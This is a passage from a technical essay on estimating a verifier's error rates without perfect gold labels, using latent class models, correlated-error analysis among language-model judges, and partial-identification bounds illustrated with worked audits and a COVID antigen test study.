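| Test 2: sensitivity, false-positive rate | 76%, 13% | 63%, 36% |
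| Test 3: sensitivity, false-positive rate | 90%, 31% | 75%, 54% |

The tests agreed with each other for reasons other than impairment, but the model attributed all of that agreement to their accuracy. The model estimated that 99% of the subjects who were positive on all three tests were impaired, but only 63% were. The test results could not have revealed the error, because the model had seven parameters and the data had only seven free cells. Pepe and Janes advise strongly against latent class analysis with only three tests.

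The same thing can happen to a verifier audit without any rater making unusual mistakes. Suppose the criterion for a maths solution is sound reasoning, and 600 of the 6,000 outputs with the right final answer reached it through faulty steps. The verifier and the gold labels check only the answer, with the same error rates as before. The third rater checks the reasoning, accepting 90% of sound solutions and 10% of all others. The three are independent conditional on whether the final answer is right, so the model perfectly recovers the division between right and wrong answers and estimates the verifier's false-positive rate at 1%. By the intended criterion, the verifier accepts 570 of the 600 faulty solutions and 40 of the 4,000 wrong answers, so its false-positive rate is 610 / 4,600, or 13.3%. The third rater is the only one that applies the intended criterion, but the model estimates its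 recall at 82% instead of 90%.

Language-model judges call for further caution because judges with similar training data may agree for the same wrong reason. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes the hidden variable in its model of a judge panel as the panel's consensus, not the correct answer. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on 23% of items.

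*Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, a study of tuberculosis outside the lungs, defends latent class models on the grounds that comparing a test with one imperfect reference, or with a fixed combination of several, also gives imperfect estimates. It argues that a latent class model can at least take account of what is known about each test.

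Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Improving interpretation of latent class models for diagnostic tests*, accept much of the objection. As a remedy, they ask the analyst to state what each test measures, which may differ from the disease, and to draw a diagram of how these quantities depend on one another. The diagram determines how many hidden classes the model needs and what each one stands for. In their simulations, ignoring the difference between what a test measures and the disease could bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. In the maths example, the diagram would have separate nodes for a right answer and sound reasoning, and the model would have three classes.

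This addresses the complaint that the class is undefined, but the auditor still depends on the diagram being right. Three accept-or-reject raters also give too few cells for a third class. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, the 2007 journal version of Pepe and Janes's paper, likewise calls for a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the test results arise. An auditor can get some of that knowledge with little effort by reading outputs. In the maths example, a random sample of 50 outputs accepted by both the verifier and the gold labels would contain about five with faulty reasoning, enough to show that the class isn't the intended one.

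Competent raters would disagree on some criteria however they were defined, because whether an explanation is clear or a summary covers the important points is partly a matter of judgement. Suppose three careful reviewers agree on 90% of outputs, half of them good and half bad, and each is equally likely to accept or reject any of the remaining 10%. A two-class model estimates each reviewer's recall at 97.4% and false-positive rate at 2.6%, although none of them has made a mistake. A verifier that rejected every contested output would also get an estimated recall below 100%, because the model treats some of those outputs as good.

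Adding reviewers would only measure this disagreement more precisely. The auditor can narrow the criterion until competent reviewers agree, or report the contested outputs as a separate category and calculate the verifier's error rates on the rest. If neither is practical, the auditor can only report the verifier's agreement with a named group of reviewers.

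## When the verifier and the gold labels make the same mistakes

Latent class models and the correction for known error rates both assume conditional independence, but the verifier and the gold labels may be wrong on the same outputs for several reasons.

### Causes of shared errors

The simplest cause is a shared answer key. If the verifier and the annotators check outputs against the same wrong reference answer, both will usually accept outputs that repeat it and reject correct ones.

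Annotators who can see the verifier's verdict may copy it. If the annotators in the running audit did this without checking the verdict for a random tenth of the outputs, they would copy about 34 of the verifier's errors into the labels. That is five times the number of shared errors expected by chance in the whole audit.

Related models may also make the same mistakes, for instance when one language model is the verifier and another, trained on similar data, writes the gold labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

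Raters who have nothing else in common can still find the same outputs hard. Suppose two raters each err on 15% of the hardest tenth of outputs and never on the rest, and their errors are independent within that tenth. Each rater is wrong on 1.5% of all outputs, so independence would predict that both are wrong on 0.015², or 0.0225%. In fact both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.15², or 0.225%, which is ten times as many. In general,

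share on which both are wrong = product of the average error rates + covariance of the error rates across outputs

The second term is positive whenever outputs that are harder for one rater tend to be harder for the other.

The correction for known error rates could fail just because some outputs are harder to judge than others. Suppose the verifier in the running audit rejects half of the hardest tenth of correct outputs, the gold labels mark 20% of that tenth incorrect, and neither makes mistakes on the other correct outputs. The verifier still rejects 5% of all correct outputs and the gold labels still mark 2% incorrect, but the number of correct outputs that both get wrong rises from 6 to 60. The corrected false-positive rate would then be −0.4%.

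*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence* finds that a shared factor produces the largest covariance when it has only two levels and a very strong effect on both tests. A faulty answer key fits this description because the key for a prompt is either right or wrong, and a wrong key misleads nearly every rater who uses it.

In medicine, the causes of shared test errors often differ between sick and healthy patients. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, point out that many tests detect severe infections more easily, while a different parasite may trigger false positives on several tests in people without the disease. Similarly, the verifier and the annotators may both reject a correct solution in an unusual format, or both accept a wrong one that looks polished.

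### The three-rater audit with shared errors

In the running audit, a latent class model with three independent raters recovered the verifier's true false-positive rate of 1%. Now return to the version in which the verifier also accepts all 80 incorrect outputs that the gold labels wrongly accept, so that its true false-positive rate is 3.0%. The third rater is the same as before, and its errors are still independent of the other two raters' errors. A latent class model that assumes independence gives these estimates:

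| | True value | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs correct | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| Verifier: recall | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Verifier: false-positive rate | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Gold false-reject rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Gold false-accept rate | 2.0% | 0% |
| Third rater: recall | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| Third rater: false-positive rate | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The model counts the shared errors as correct outputs, so its estimate of the number of correct outputs is about 80 too high. The third rater rejects 72 of these 80 errors, but it also rejects 559 correct outputs that the verifier and the gold labels accept. The model can therefore fit the extra 72 rejections by slightly lowering its estimate of the third rater's recall.

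The data show almost no sign of the problem. The fitted model reproduces each of the eight pattern counts to within about three outputs, far less than the usual sampling variation. A standard test of fit would need about 100,000 outputs to have a good chance of detecting the discrepancy. With 10,000, an auditor would report a false-positive rate of 1.0% with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.4%.

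Such overestimates of accuracy are common. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) builds on a result that John Uebersax published in 1988. Suppose that a rater's chance of accepting an output depends only on the output's hidden class in the model, and that the rater accepts outputs in the "correct" class at least as often as those in the "incorrect" class. If the hidden class differs from true correctness, the truly incorrect outputs are a mixture of the two classes. The rater's true false-positive rate is then a weighted average of its acceptance rates in the two classes, so it can't be lower than the rate in the "incorrect" class, which is the model's estimate of the false-positive rate. The same argument applies to wrong rejections.

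The premise may not hold for some raters. In the running audit, the third rater's labels depend on true correctness, not on the hidden class, and the model underestimates that rater's accuracy.

Spencer describes a survey in which researchers could check the model against official records. Three questions asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in different words, about poor or failing grades. The aim was to identify anyone who had ever received a D or an F. Here an error is a graduate with such a grade whose answer didn't reveal it:

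| Question | Latent class estimate of missed cases | Missed cases according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| Worst grade received | 1.2% | 25.0% |

This probably happened because many graduates who concealed or forgot a bad grade did so in all three of their answers, which made the consistent answers look like independent confirmations.

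### Models that allow dependence

The most direct remedy is to add the dependence to the model. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, describe two ways of doing this. One uses covariances, following a 1985 paper by Vacek. If two raters have recalls R₁ and R₂, their verdicts on correct outputs have these probabilities:

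both accept = R₁R₂ + c₁

only the first accepts = R₁(1 − R₂) − c₁

only the second accepts = (1 − R₁)R₂ − c₁

both reject = (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) + c₁

A larger covariance c₁ means that the verifier and the gold labels agree more often on correct outputs, with both recalls unchanged. Its maximum is the smaller recall minus R₁R₂. A second covariance, c₀, plays the same role for incorrect outputs, with false-positive rates in place of recalls. In the audit with 80 shared errors, c₀ is 0.02 − 0.0298 × 0.02, or 0.0194, the maximum for those false-positive rates.

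The other approach uses a *random effect*, an unobserved score s that each output carries and that influences several raters at once. The scores follow a standard normal distribution, and rater j accepts an output with probability

Φ(aⱼ + bⱼs)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, which turns any number into a probability. Each rater has one pair of values a and b for correct outputs and another for incorrect ones. If every b is zero, the raters are independent again. A large b means that the rater's verdict depends heavily on the score, which might represent difficulty or how polished an output looks.

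Both approaches add unknowns, and the auditor has only the pattern counts from which to estimate them:

| | Three raters | Four raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cells | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Parameters: independent errors | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| One dependent pair, both classes | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Every pair dependent, both classes | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Random effect, one b per class for all raters | 9 | 11 | 13 |
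| Random effect, separate b for each rater | 13 | 17 | 21 |

With three raters, the independence model already uses all seven cells, so adding even one covariance leaves too many unknowns. Four raters are enough for a single dependent pair by this count, but the auditor must know which pair it is. A random effect removes the need to choose a pair but imposes a different restriction. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, note that a single random effect cannot describe four tests in which the first two depend on each other, as do the last two, but the pairs are unrelated.

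Adding a fourth rater to the running audit shows why it matters to know which two raters share errors. Suppose the fourth rater is another language model with a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 10% and independent errors. The verifier and the gold labels both accept about 121 outputs that the two language models both reject. Without shared errors there would be only about 56, so the auditor can tell that some raters share errors. In fact, the verifier and the gold labels share wrong acceptances, but the table would look nearly the same if the two language models shared wrong rejections of correct outputs. The verifier's estimated false-positive rate is about 3% under the true explanation and about 1% under the other.

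Reading the 121 outputs would quickly show whether the verifier shares errors with the gold labels or the two language models share errors with each other. About 65 of the outputs would be incorrect in the first case, and almost none in the second.

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that this is a general problem. If an analyst chooses the wrong form of dependence, the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased. With few tests, models that assume different forms can fit almost equally well but give different accuracy estimates, so likelihoods and other checks of fit may not reveal which form is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of studies of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and few verifier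 audits will have more than ten raters.

### Simulations of misspecified dependence

Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests on 500 patients, half of them infected. Four were blood tests whose results could depend on one another, and the fifth was a bacterial culture that was independent of them and detected 65% of infections. They compared a model that treated culture as perfect with latent class models that made different assumptions about dependence.

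Treating culture as perfect made the blood tests' specificity look 10 to 20 percentage points too low, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. When the blood tests were dependent among infected patients, a model that wrongly assumed independence gave nearly unbiased estimates of their specificity, but its intervals for culture's specificity contained the true value only 8% of the time. Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is much better than wrongly treating a reference as perfect.

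That conclusion doesn't apply to every verifier audit. The culture missed a third of infections, whereas the gold labels in the running audit are wrong on only 2% of outputs. With the 80 shared errors, treating the gold labels as perfect gives a false-positive rate of 3.8%, which is closer to the true 3.0% than the latent class estimate of 1.0%. This is partly luck, because the gold labels' wrong rejections happen to offset the wrong acceptances they share with the verifier.

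Keddie and colleagues also re-analysed real test results for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, from 320 patients. Under different assumptions about the dependence between tests, the estimated sensitivity of culture ranged from 60% to 74%, and the estimated specificity of one blood test, an ELISA, from 88% to 98%. The model that fitted best allowed dependence between tests in both infected and uninfected patients.

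A common method for finding dependent raters from the data can flag the wrong pair. It fits the independence model and then looks for pairs of raters whose agreement the model fails to explain. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested this method on 504,000 simulated data sets. Each had four tests, of which only the first two were dependent, and only among the sick. The method flagged the dependent pair in 12.1% of data sets and the other two tests, which were independent, in 64.9%.

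One of their examples shows why. All four tests have 90% sensitivity and specificity, half of the patients are sick, and dependence between the first two tests raises their agreement from 82% to 87%. The independence model can fit this only by overestimating the accuracy of the first two tests, and it predicts 86% agreement between them. To compensate, it underestimates the accuracy of the last two tests and predicts that they agree on 79% of patients, when they actually agree on 82%. The unexplained agreement therefore appears in the wrong pair. The check found the right pair in some cases where the other two tests were much more accurate, but the independence model's estimates were already nearly unbiased in those cases.

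Detecting only that the model doesn't fit was easier but still unreliable. The same check found a problem with at least one pair in 74.3% of data sets overall, and in 58.5% of those with 500 patients. Across all settings, the model overestimated the sensitivity of the dependent tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true values about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, this fell to 5%, because a larger sample narrows the interval around a biased estimate.

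The size of the bias varies a great deal. The 2016 paper *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* found that ignoring dependence generally caused little bias when the shared factor had a moderate effect. How well the independence model fits is a poor guide to the size of its bias. In simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues based on HIV tests, the model fitted badly but its accuracy estimates were unbiased. In the running audit, it fits almost perfectly but estimates the false-positive rate at a third of its true value.

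The 2026 study also tested log-linear models, which represent dependence by adding a term for each pair of tests to the logarithm of the expected counts. When the researchers specified the right pairs, bias was substantially lower than when they assumed independence, but some remained in moderate samples. In a setting based on childhood tuberculosis, with 2,000 patients, even the model that had generated the data overestimated one test's sensitivity by 7 percentage points on average. The bias was smaller with 5,000 patients.

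For cases where nobody knows which pairs to include, they included every pair and used shrinkage priors, which pull small dependence terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when they allowed dependence only among the sick. When they allowed it in both classes, only 78% of fits converged, and no more than 59% did with 5,000 patients. Someone auditing a verifier would normally have to allow dependence in both classes, since shared wrong acceptances and shared wrong rejections are both plausible.

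### Panels of language models

One could try to get enough raters by adding more language models as judges. Kohli tested nine such judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority vote of 100 people served as the correct answer.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an *effective number* of independent votes:

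effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The average of nine votes with a pairwise correlation of 0.391 varies as much as the average of about 2.2 independent votes. As the number of votes grows, this effective number approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, so the average of any number of similar judges would vary more than the average of three independent votes.

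All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Dawid–Skene and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and simulated panels, even with access to the correct answers. On two other sentence datasets and a task that asked judges to choose the better of two responses, the panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

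Some of this correlation may come from the human labels. Kohli deliberately sampled items with different levels of human disagreement, and if nine judges prefer a defensible minority reading of a contested item, they all count as wrong. The figure is therefore a less certain measure of the judges' mistakes. But judges in an audit also count as wrong together whenever they agree on a criterion that differs from the intended one.

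### Repeated ratings from one judge

Sampling several verdicts from the same language model adds even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgments at Google from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether each of 250 responses agreed with a reference answer, ten times under each of three prompts. One prompt omitted the reference answer. The researchers treated human labels as the truth.

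On the easier part of the benchmark, the correlation between two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 among items with the same true label. Ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The usual latent class model for such data treats the number of acceptances per item as a mixture of two binomial distributions, one for correct responses and one for incorrect ones. It assumes that an item's ten ratings are independent given the true label. If a judge always repeated its verdict on an item, the counts would all be 0 or 10, and fitting the model would give an estimated error rate of zero, however often the judge was wrong.

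Zhang and Martinez fitted this model in 42 settings, one for each combination of judge, prompt and part of the benchmark. In every setting, the model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate (the false-positive rate) excluded the value computed from human labels. The model also underestimated the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates every time, by a median of 31 percentage points.

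They address this with a *beta-binomial* model, in which each item has its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1). The average of these probabilities is the judge's recall for correct items and its false-positive rate for incorrect ones. The model adds one parameter, ρ, which is the correlation between two ratings of the same item. When ρ is zero, the model reduces to the binomial one.

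On the easier part of the benchmark, the new model's intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-based value in 19 of 21 settings. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 points for the binomial model. That width accurately reflects how little information the ratings provide, but intervals this wide couldn't distinguish a false acceptance rate of 1% from one of 3%. On the harder part, the new model's intervals contained the human-based value in only 12 of 21 settings. Seven of the nine misses came from settings where the judge had no reference answer and accepted incorrect responses at least as often as correct ones.

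Whether the parameters are identified depends on the number of ratings per item:

- If ρ is known, three ratings are enough.
- If ρ is unknown, at least four are necessary, but four are not always sufficient.
- Five or more are enough for almost all parameter values.

These conditions require the judge to accept correct items more often than incorrect ones. If the judge's J is zero, the share of correct items is not identified, and if J is negative, the model returns the solution with the classes swapped. Identification also fails when ρ is exactly 1, because every rating after the first repeats it.

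With four ratings, the item counts have four free probabilities and the model has four parameters, but Zhang and Martinez found two solutions that give exactly the same distribution of counts:

| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items correct | 50% | 25.1% |
| False acceptance rate | 15% | 38.3% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 5.3% |
| Correlation ρ | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A fifth rating distinguishes them in principle, but estimates can still be poor when ρ is high. In simulations with 250 items, ten ratings per item and a true total error rate of 25%, the model underestimated that rate by 1.6 percentage points when ρ was 0.5, 10 points when ρ was 0.75 and almost 19 points when ρ was 0.9. With the benchmark's own prompt, six of the seven real judges had correlations above 0.7 on the easier part.

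The beta-binomial model accounts only for the correlation among one judge's repeated ratings, not for errors that the judge shares with the gold labels. Zhang and Martinez also found some human labels that were difficult to adjudicate.

### Which added information helps

More outputs of the same kind don't restore identification. In the three-rater audit, they would only narrow the interval around 1.0%. More ratings from the same judge quickly stop helping. In all of Zhang and Martinez's settings, even an unlimited number would have been worth at most 3.13 independent ratings. Adding judges that share the existing errors makes the wrong answer look better supported.

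With three raters, splitting the outputs into easy and hard prompts gives 14 free cells, enough by count to estimate a covariance for one pair of raters. But the error rates must be the same in both groups, as in Hui and Walter's design, and so must the covariance.

Measuring the cause of the shared errors can help if the measurement is good. For instance, an auditor who knows which prompts have faulty answer keys can analyse those prompts separately. Rough measures of difficulty have worked less well. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, which explained 6.8% of the panel's accuracy gap with three groups and 13.5% with ten. In Zhang and Martinez's study, the judges' own difficulty ratings explained 0% to 35% of the excess variation.

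The analyst can also supply the covariance from outside knowledge. Dendukuri and Joseph show that this works if the analyst knows the covariance precisely. Otherwise, with fewer than four tests, the answer depends on the analyst's prior assumptions however large the sample. A fourth rater with unrelated errors can replace some of that knowledge, but only if the analyst knows which raters are dependent.

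The most dependable addition is true labels for a random sample of outputs. *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a research summary from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a follow-up paper in which Albert and Dodd found that even a small percentage of gold-standard results made the accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Zhang and Martinez prove that their model is identified from two ratings per item when some true labels are available, even for a judge that is worse than chance.

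In their experiments, labeling 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct items from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points in the 35 settings where J was positive. They chose the labeled items to match the true proportions of correct and incorrect responses, so a random sample would probably help less. The labels also didn't improve the classification of the remaining items.

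The third rater in the running audit can show the auditor where to use such labels. The verifier and the gold labels both accept 631 outputs that the third rater rejects, and 72 of these are incorrect. A random sample of 100 of these outputs would contain about 11 incorrect ones, whereas the latent class model implies that there are none. The remaining eight shared errors are among the 5,035 outputs that all three raters accept, so the auditor needs a separate random sample from that group. The expert who checks these samples must also work without the faulty answer key, because relying on it would lead them to mark all 80 errors as correct.

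## Bounds that do not assume independent errors

An auditor who can't justify assuming independent errors, and has no true labels, can still bound the verifier's false-positive rate by finding every value consistent with the audit table. Economists call this approach *partial identification*, and the values consistent with both the data and the stated assumptions form the *identified set*. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), the aim is to show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

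### From the audit table to a range

Suppose the auditor knows that the gold labels in the running audit are wrong on 2% of correct outputs and 2% of incorrect outputs, but not which of these errors the verifier shares. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 6,000 correct outputs, so the gold labels mark 80 incorrect outputs as "correct" and 120 correct outputs as "incorrect". The auditor doesn't know how many of these 200 outputs the verifier accepted.

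In the column labeled "correct", the verifier accepts 5,586.8 outputs and rejects 373.2. It could have accepted all 80 of the incorrect outputs in this column or rejected them all, so the column contains between 0 and 80 false positives. In the column labeled "incorrect", the verifier accepts 153.2 outputs. If it accepted all 120 of the correct outputs in this column, 33.2 of the accepted outputs are false positives. If it accepted none of them, all 153.2 are.

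| Gold label | Accepted | Wrong labels in the column | Fewest false positives | Most false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 5,586.8 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| "Incorrect" | 153.2 | 120 | 33.2 | 153.2 |
| Total | 5,740 | 200 | 33.2 | 233.2 |

Dividing by the 4,000 incorrect outputs gives a false-positive rate between 0.8% and 5.8%. For other audits, the limits are:

- Labeled "correct": at least max(0, wrong labels − rejected) and at most min(wrong labels, accepted).
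- Labeled "incorrect": at least max(0, accepted − wrong labels) and at most min(accepted, column total − wrong labels).

Obradović derived these bounds for medical tests and proved that they are *sharp*, meaning that no value between them can be excluded without a further assumption. The proof relies on the two columns not constraining each other. Wherever the 80 outputs fall in the first column, the 120 can fall anywhere in the second, so the auditor can add the column limits.

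The range comes from not knowing how many of the 200 gold-label errors the verifier repeats. If it repeats S of them, the number of false positives is 33.2 + S. Under independence, S is 6.8, which gives the 1% rate. If the verifier repeats all 200, the rate is 5.8%.

In the version of the audit where the verifier also accepts all 80 outputs that the gold labels wrongly pass, the calculation again gives a range of 0.8% to 5.8%, which contains the true rate of 3.0%. Re-checking the disagreements, correcting the estimate assuming independent errors, and fitting a latent class model all gave about 1% instead.

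The range is five percentage points wide because there are 200 gold errors and 4,000 incorrect outputs. With the same gold error rates, the range would be 2.5 points wide if 20% of the outputs were correct and 10 points wide if 80% were. Better labels narrow the range, which would be 1.0% to 1.5% if the gold labels were wrong on only 0.2% of each class and the errors were independent.

The identified set would still run from 0.8% to 5.8% with unlimited outputs, because more outputs reduce only the sampling error in its two ends. With 10,000 outputs, each end has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so an interval that allows for sampling error runs from roughly 0.2% to 6.4%. With a million outputs, that interval would still run from 0.8% to 5.9%.

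### Recall and the false-positive rate move together

The same calculation puts recall between 91.8% and 95.1%, but the auditor can't combine any recall in that range with any false-positive rate in the other. The verifier accepts 5,740 outputs in total, so

6,000 × recall + 4,000 × false-positive rate = 5,740

This is the equation of a line. If one more of the accepted outputs is incorrect, one fewer is correct, so recall falls whenever the false-positive rate rises. In the best case, recall is 95.1% and the false-positive rate is 0.8%; in the worst, they are 91.8% and 5.8%. Between these two cases, precision falls from 99.4% to 95.9% and Youden's J from 0.94 to 0.86.

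The apparent rates, 93.7% and 3.8%, each lie within their own range, but they cannot both be correct, because a verifier with those rates would accept 5,776 outputs. An auditor who trusts the gold error rates can draw this conclusion without assuming anything about shared errors.

Obradović shows that ignoring the line also widens the bounds in later calculations. Suppose the verifier, with unchanged error rates, accepts 40% of a new batch of outputs. The points on the line imply that between 39.8% and 41.5% of the batch is correct. Allowing any pair of values from the two ranges would widen this to between 38.3% and 43.1%.

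### The tendency to wrongly agree

An auditor can narrow the range with a weaker assumption than a full model of how the verifier's errors depend on errors in the gold labels. Obradović defines a *tendency to wrongly agree*, which means that among outputs of one true class with incorrect gold labels, the verifier is also wrong at least half the time. This formalizes an idea from Valenstein, who gave a numerical example in which the new test repeats every error of the reference.

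If the tendency holds for both classes in the running audit, the verifier accepts at least 40 of the 80 incorrect outputs labeled "correct" and rejects at least 60 of the 120 correct outputs labeled "incorrect". S is then at least 100, and the false-positive rate is at least 133.2 / 4,000, or 3.3%, which rules out the 1% obtained under independence. The upper bound stays at 5.8%.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the usual advice to researchers who use partial identification, which is to repeat the analysis under assumptions of different strength and compare what each one achieves with how believable it is. For the running audit, the comparison looks like this:

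| Assumption about shared errors | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 5.8% | 91.8% to 95.1% |
| Tendency to wrongly agree, incorrect outputs only | 1.8% to 5.8% | 91.8% to 94.4% |
| Tendency to wrongly agree, correct outputs only | 2.3% to 5.8% | 91.8% to 94.1% |
| Tendency to wrongly agree, both classes | 3.3% to 5.8% | 91.8% to 93.4% |
| Independence | 1.0% | 95.0% |
| Verifier repeats every gold error | 5.8% | 91.8% |

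All six rows fit the audit table equally well. The errors in the running audit are independent, so an auditor who assumed that the verifier and the gold labels tend to wrongly agree would report a range that excludes the true rate.

The assumption can also fail for just one class. In the version with 80 shared wrong acceptances, the verifier repeats all of the gold labels' wrong acceptances but only 6 of their 120 wrong rejections. Making the assumption only for incorrect outputs gives a range of 1.8% to 5.8%, which contains the true value of 3.0%. Making it for both classes raises the lower end to 3.3%, which excludes the true value. The auditor therefore has to justify the assumption separately for each class.

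### When verifiers tend to wrongly agree

In medicine, the justification for assuming that two tests tend to err together usually comes from how the tests work. For example, if a swab picks up no virus, the PCR test and the antigen test both miss a COVID-19 infection. Obradović finds this argument convincing only for infected patients. For the two tuberculosis skin tests in Hui and Walter's example, he cites an argument that the tendency may hold for both infected and uninfected people, because both tests depend on the same reaction to tuberculin.

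The closest equivalent for verifiers is a shared answer key. If the key causes most of the gold errors, it supports the assumption in both classes. The assumption is much harder to justify for a rule-based checker audited against careful people. The checker rejects correct answers in unusual formats, while the people make occasional slips, so there is little reason to expect their errors to fall on the same outputs.

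When language models provide both the verdicts and the labels, there is strong evidence that they share errors, but the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong doesn't always reach one half. If two judges have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation φ, this chance is p + φ(1 − p). Kohli's nine judges had an average error rate of 32.5% and an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 59%. The correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, which gives roughly 43% to 73% at the average error rate. With the same average correlation but error rates of 2%, the chance would be only 40%. These figures also pool all the items, whereas the assumption concerns each true class separately.

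*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. If the verifier and the model that writes the gold labels would both give the same wrong answer as the model in training, both will accept it. This supports the assumption for incorrect outputs but not for correct ones.

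Using a different kind of judge may not remove the overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The study could not separate the possible causes, including shared training, unwritten conventions in the rubrics and disagreement among the human raters.

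Counting how many known gold errors the verifier repeated would give direct evidence about dependence. These errors must come from a random re-check. If the auditor re-checked only disagreements between the verifier and the gold labels, the verifier would have repeated none of the errors found. For panels of model judges, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) likewise requires any limit on dependence to come from outside the panel's own verdicts, for example from human labels or a range fixed in advance.

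### Gold error rates known only within a range

The bounds so far assume that the auditor knows the gold error rates exactly, which is rarely true. Choi and colleagues point out that errors in human labels add uncertainty to a judge's estimated rates. Obradović's method extends easily to this case. The auditor computes the identified set for every pair of gold error rates they consider possible and keeps any value that appears in at least one of these sets, so the result is a band instead of a line.

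In the running audit, with both gold rates varying separately, the false-positive rate has these ranges:

| Each gold error rate | No assumption about shared errors | Tendency to wrongly agree, both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2% | 0.8% to 5.8% | 3.3% to 5.8% |
| Between 1.5% and 2.5% | 0.05% to 6.3% | 2.7% to 6.3% |
| Between 1% and 3% | 0% to 6.9% | 2.1% to 6.9% |

The lower end of the range reaches zero if the gold false-reject rate could be as high as about 2.5%, because wrong gold labels could then account for every accepted output labeled "incorrect". The upper end moves by only about a percentage point. So uncertain gold rates are much less damaging here than in the point correction, because the range already allows for uncertainty about shared errors.

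### The BinaxNOW study

Obradović's range for the BinaxNOW antigen test, mentioned earlier, comes from these bounds. The final results of the manufacturer's study covered 460 people tested within seven days of their first symptoms:

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| Antigen positive | 99 | 5 |
| Antigen negative | 18 | 338 |

The antigen test was negative for 18 of the 117 people with a positive PCR result, an apparent false-negative rate of 15.4%. If PCR has the assumed sensitivity of 90% and no false positives, those 117 positive results imply 130 infections, 13 of which PCR missed. The antigen test was positive for only five people with a negative PCR result, so it detected at most five of those 13 infections and missed 8 to 13 of them. Adding the other 18 gives 26 to 31 missed infections out of 130, a false-negative rate of 20% to 23.9%.

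An interim result of 8.3%, which also appeared in the test's instructions, is even further from this range than the apparent 15.4%.

The counts are also some evidence against independence. An antigen test that detected 84.6% of infections regardless of the PCR result would have found about 11 of the 13 that PCR missed, but there are only five candidates. Part of the gap could be due to chance or to PCR detecting more than 90% of infections.

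Obradović repeated the analysis with data from an independent study at a community testing site, this time comparing results with and without a tendency to wrongly agree among infected people:

| Participants | Apparent false-negative rate | No assumption about shared errors | Tendency to wrongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's study, 460 with symptoms | 15.4% | 20% to 23.9% | 20% to 23.9% |
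| Independent study, 929 with symptoms | 18.1% | 25.6% to 26.3% | 25.6% to 26.3% |
| Independent study, 877 without symptoms | 31.3% | 28.8% to 38.1% | 33.1% to 38.1% |

The assumption makes no difference for people with symptoms. So few of them had a positive antigen test and a negative PCR result that the antigen test must have missed more than half of the infections that PCR missed. This small number also makes the ranges narrow. A verifier audit will have equally narrow bounds only if one of its disagreement cells is nearly empty.

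The result depends more on the assumed accuracy of PCR. If PCR detects between 80% and 90% of infections, the range for the manufacturer's study widens to 20–32.3%, which is still entirely above the apparent rate.

### A panel of models without outside calibration

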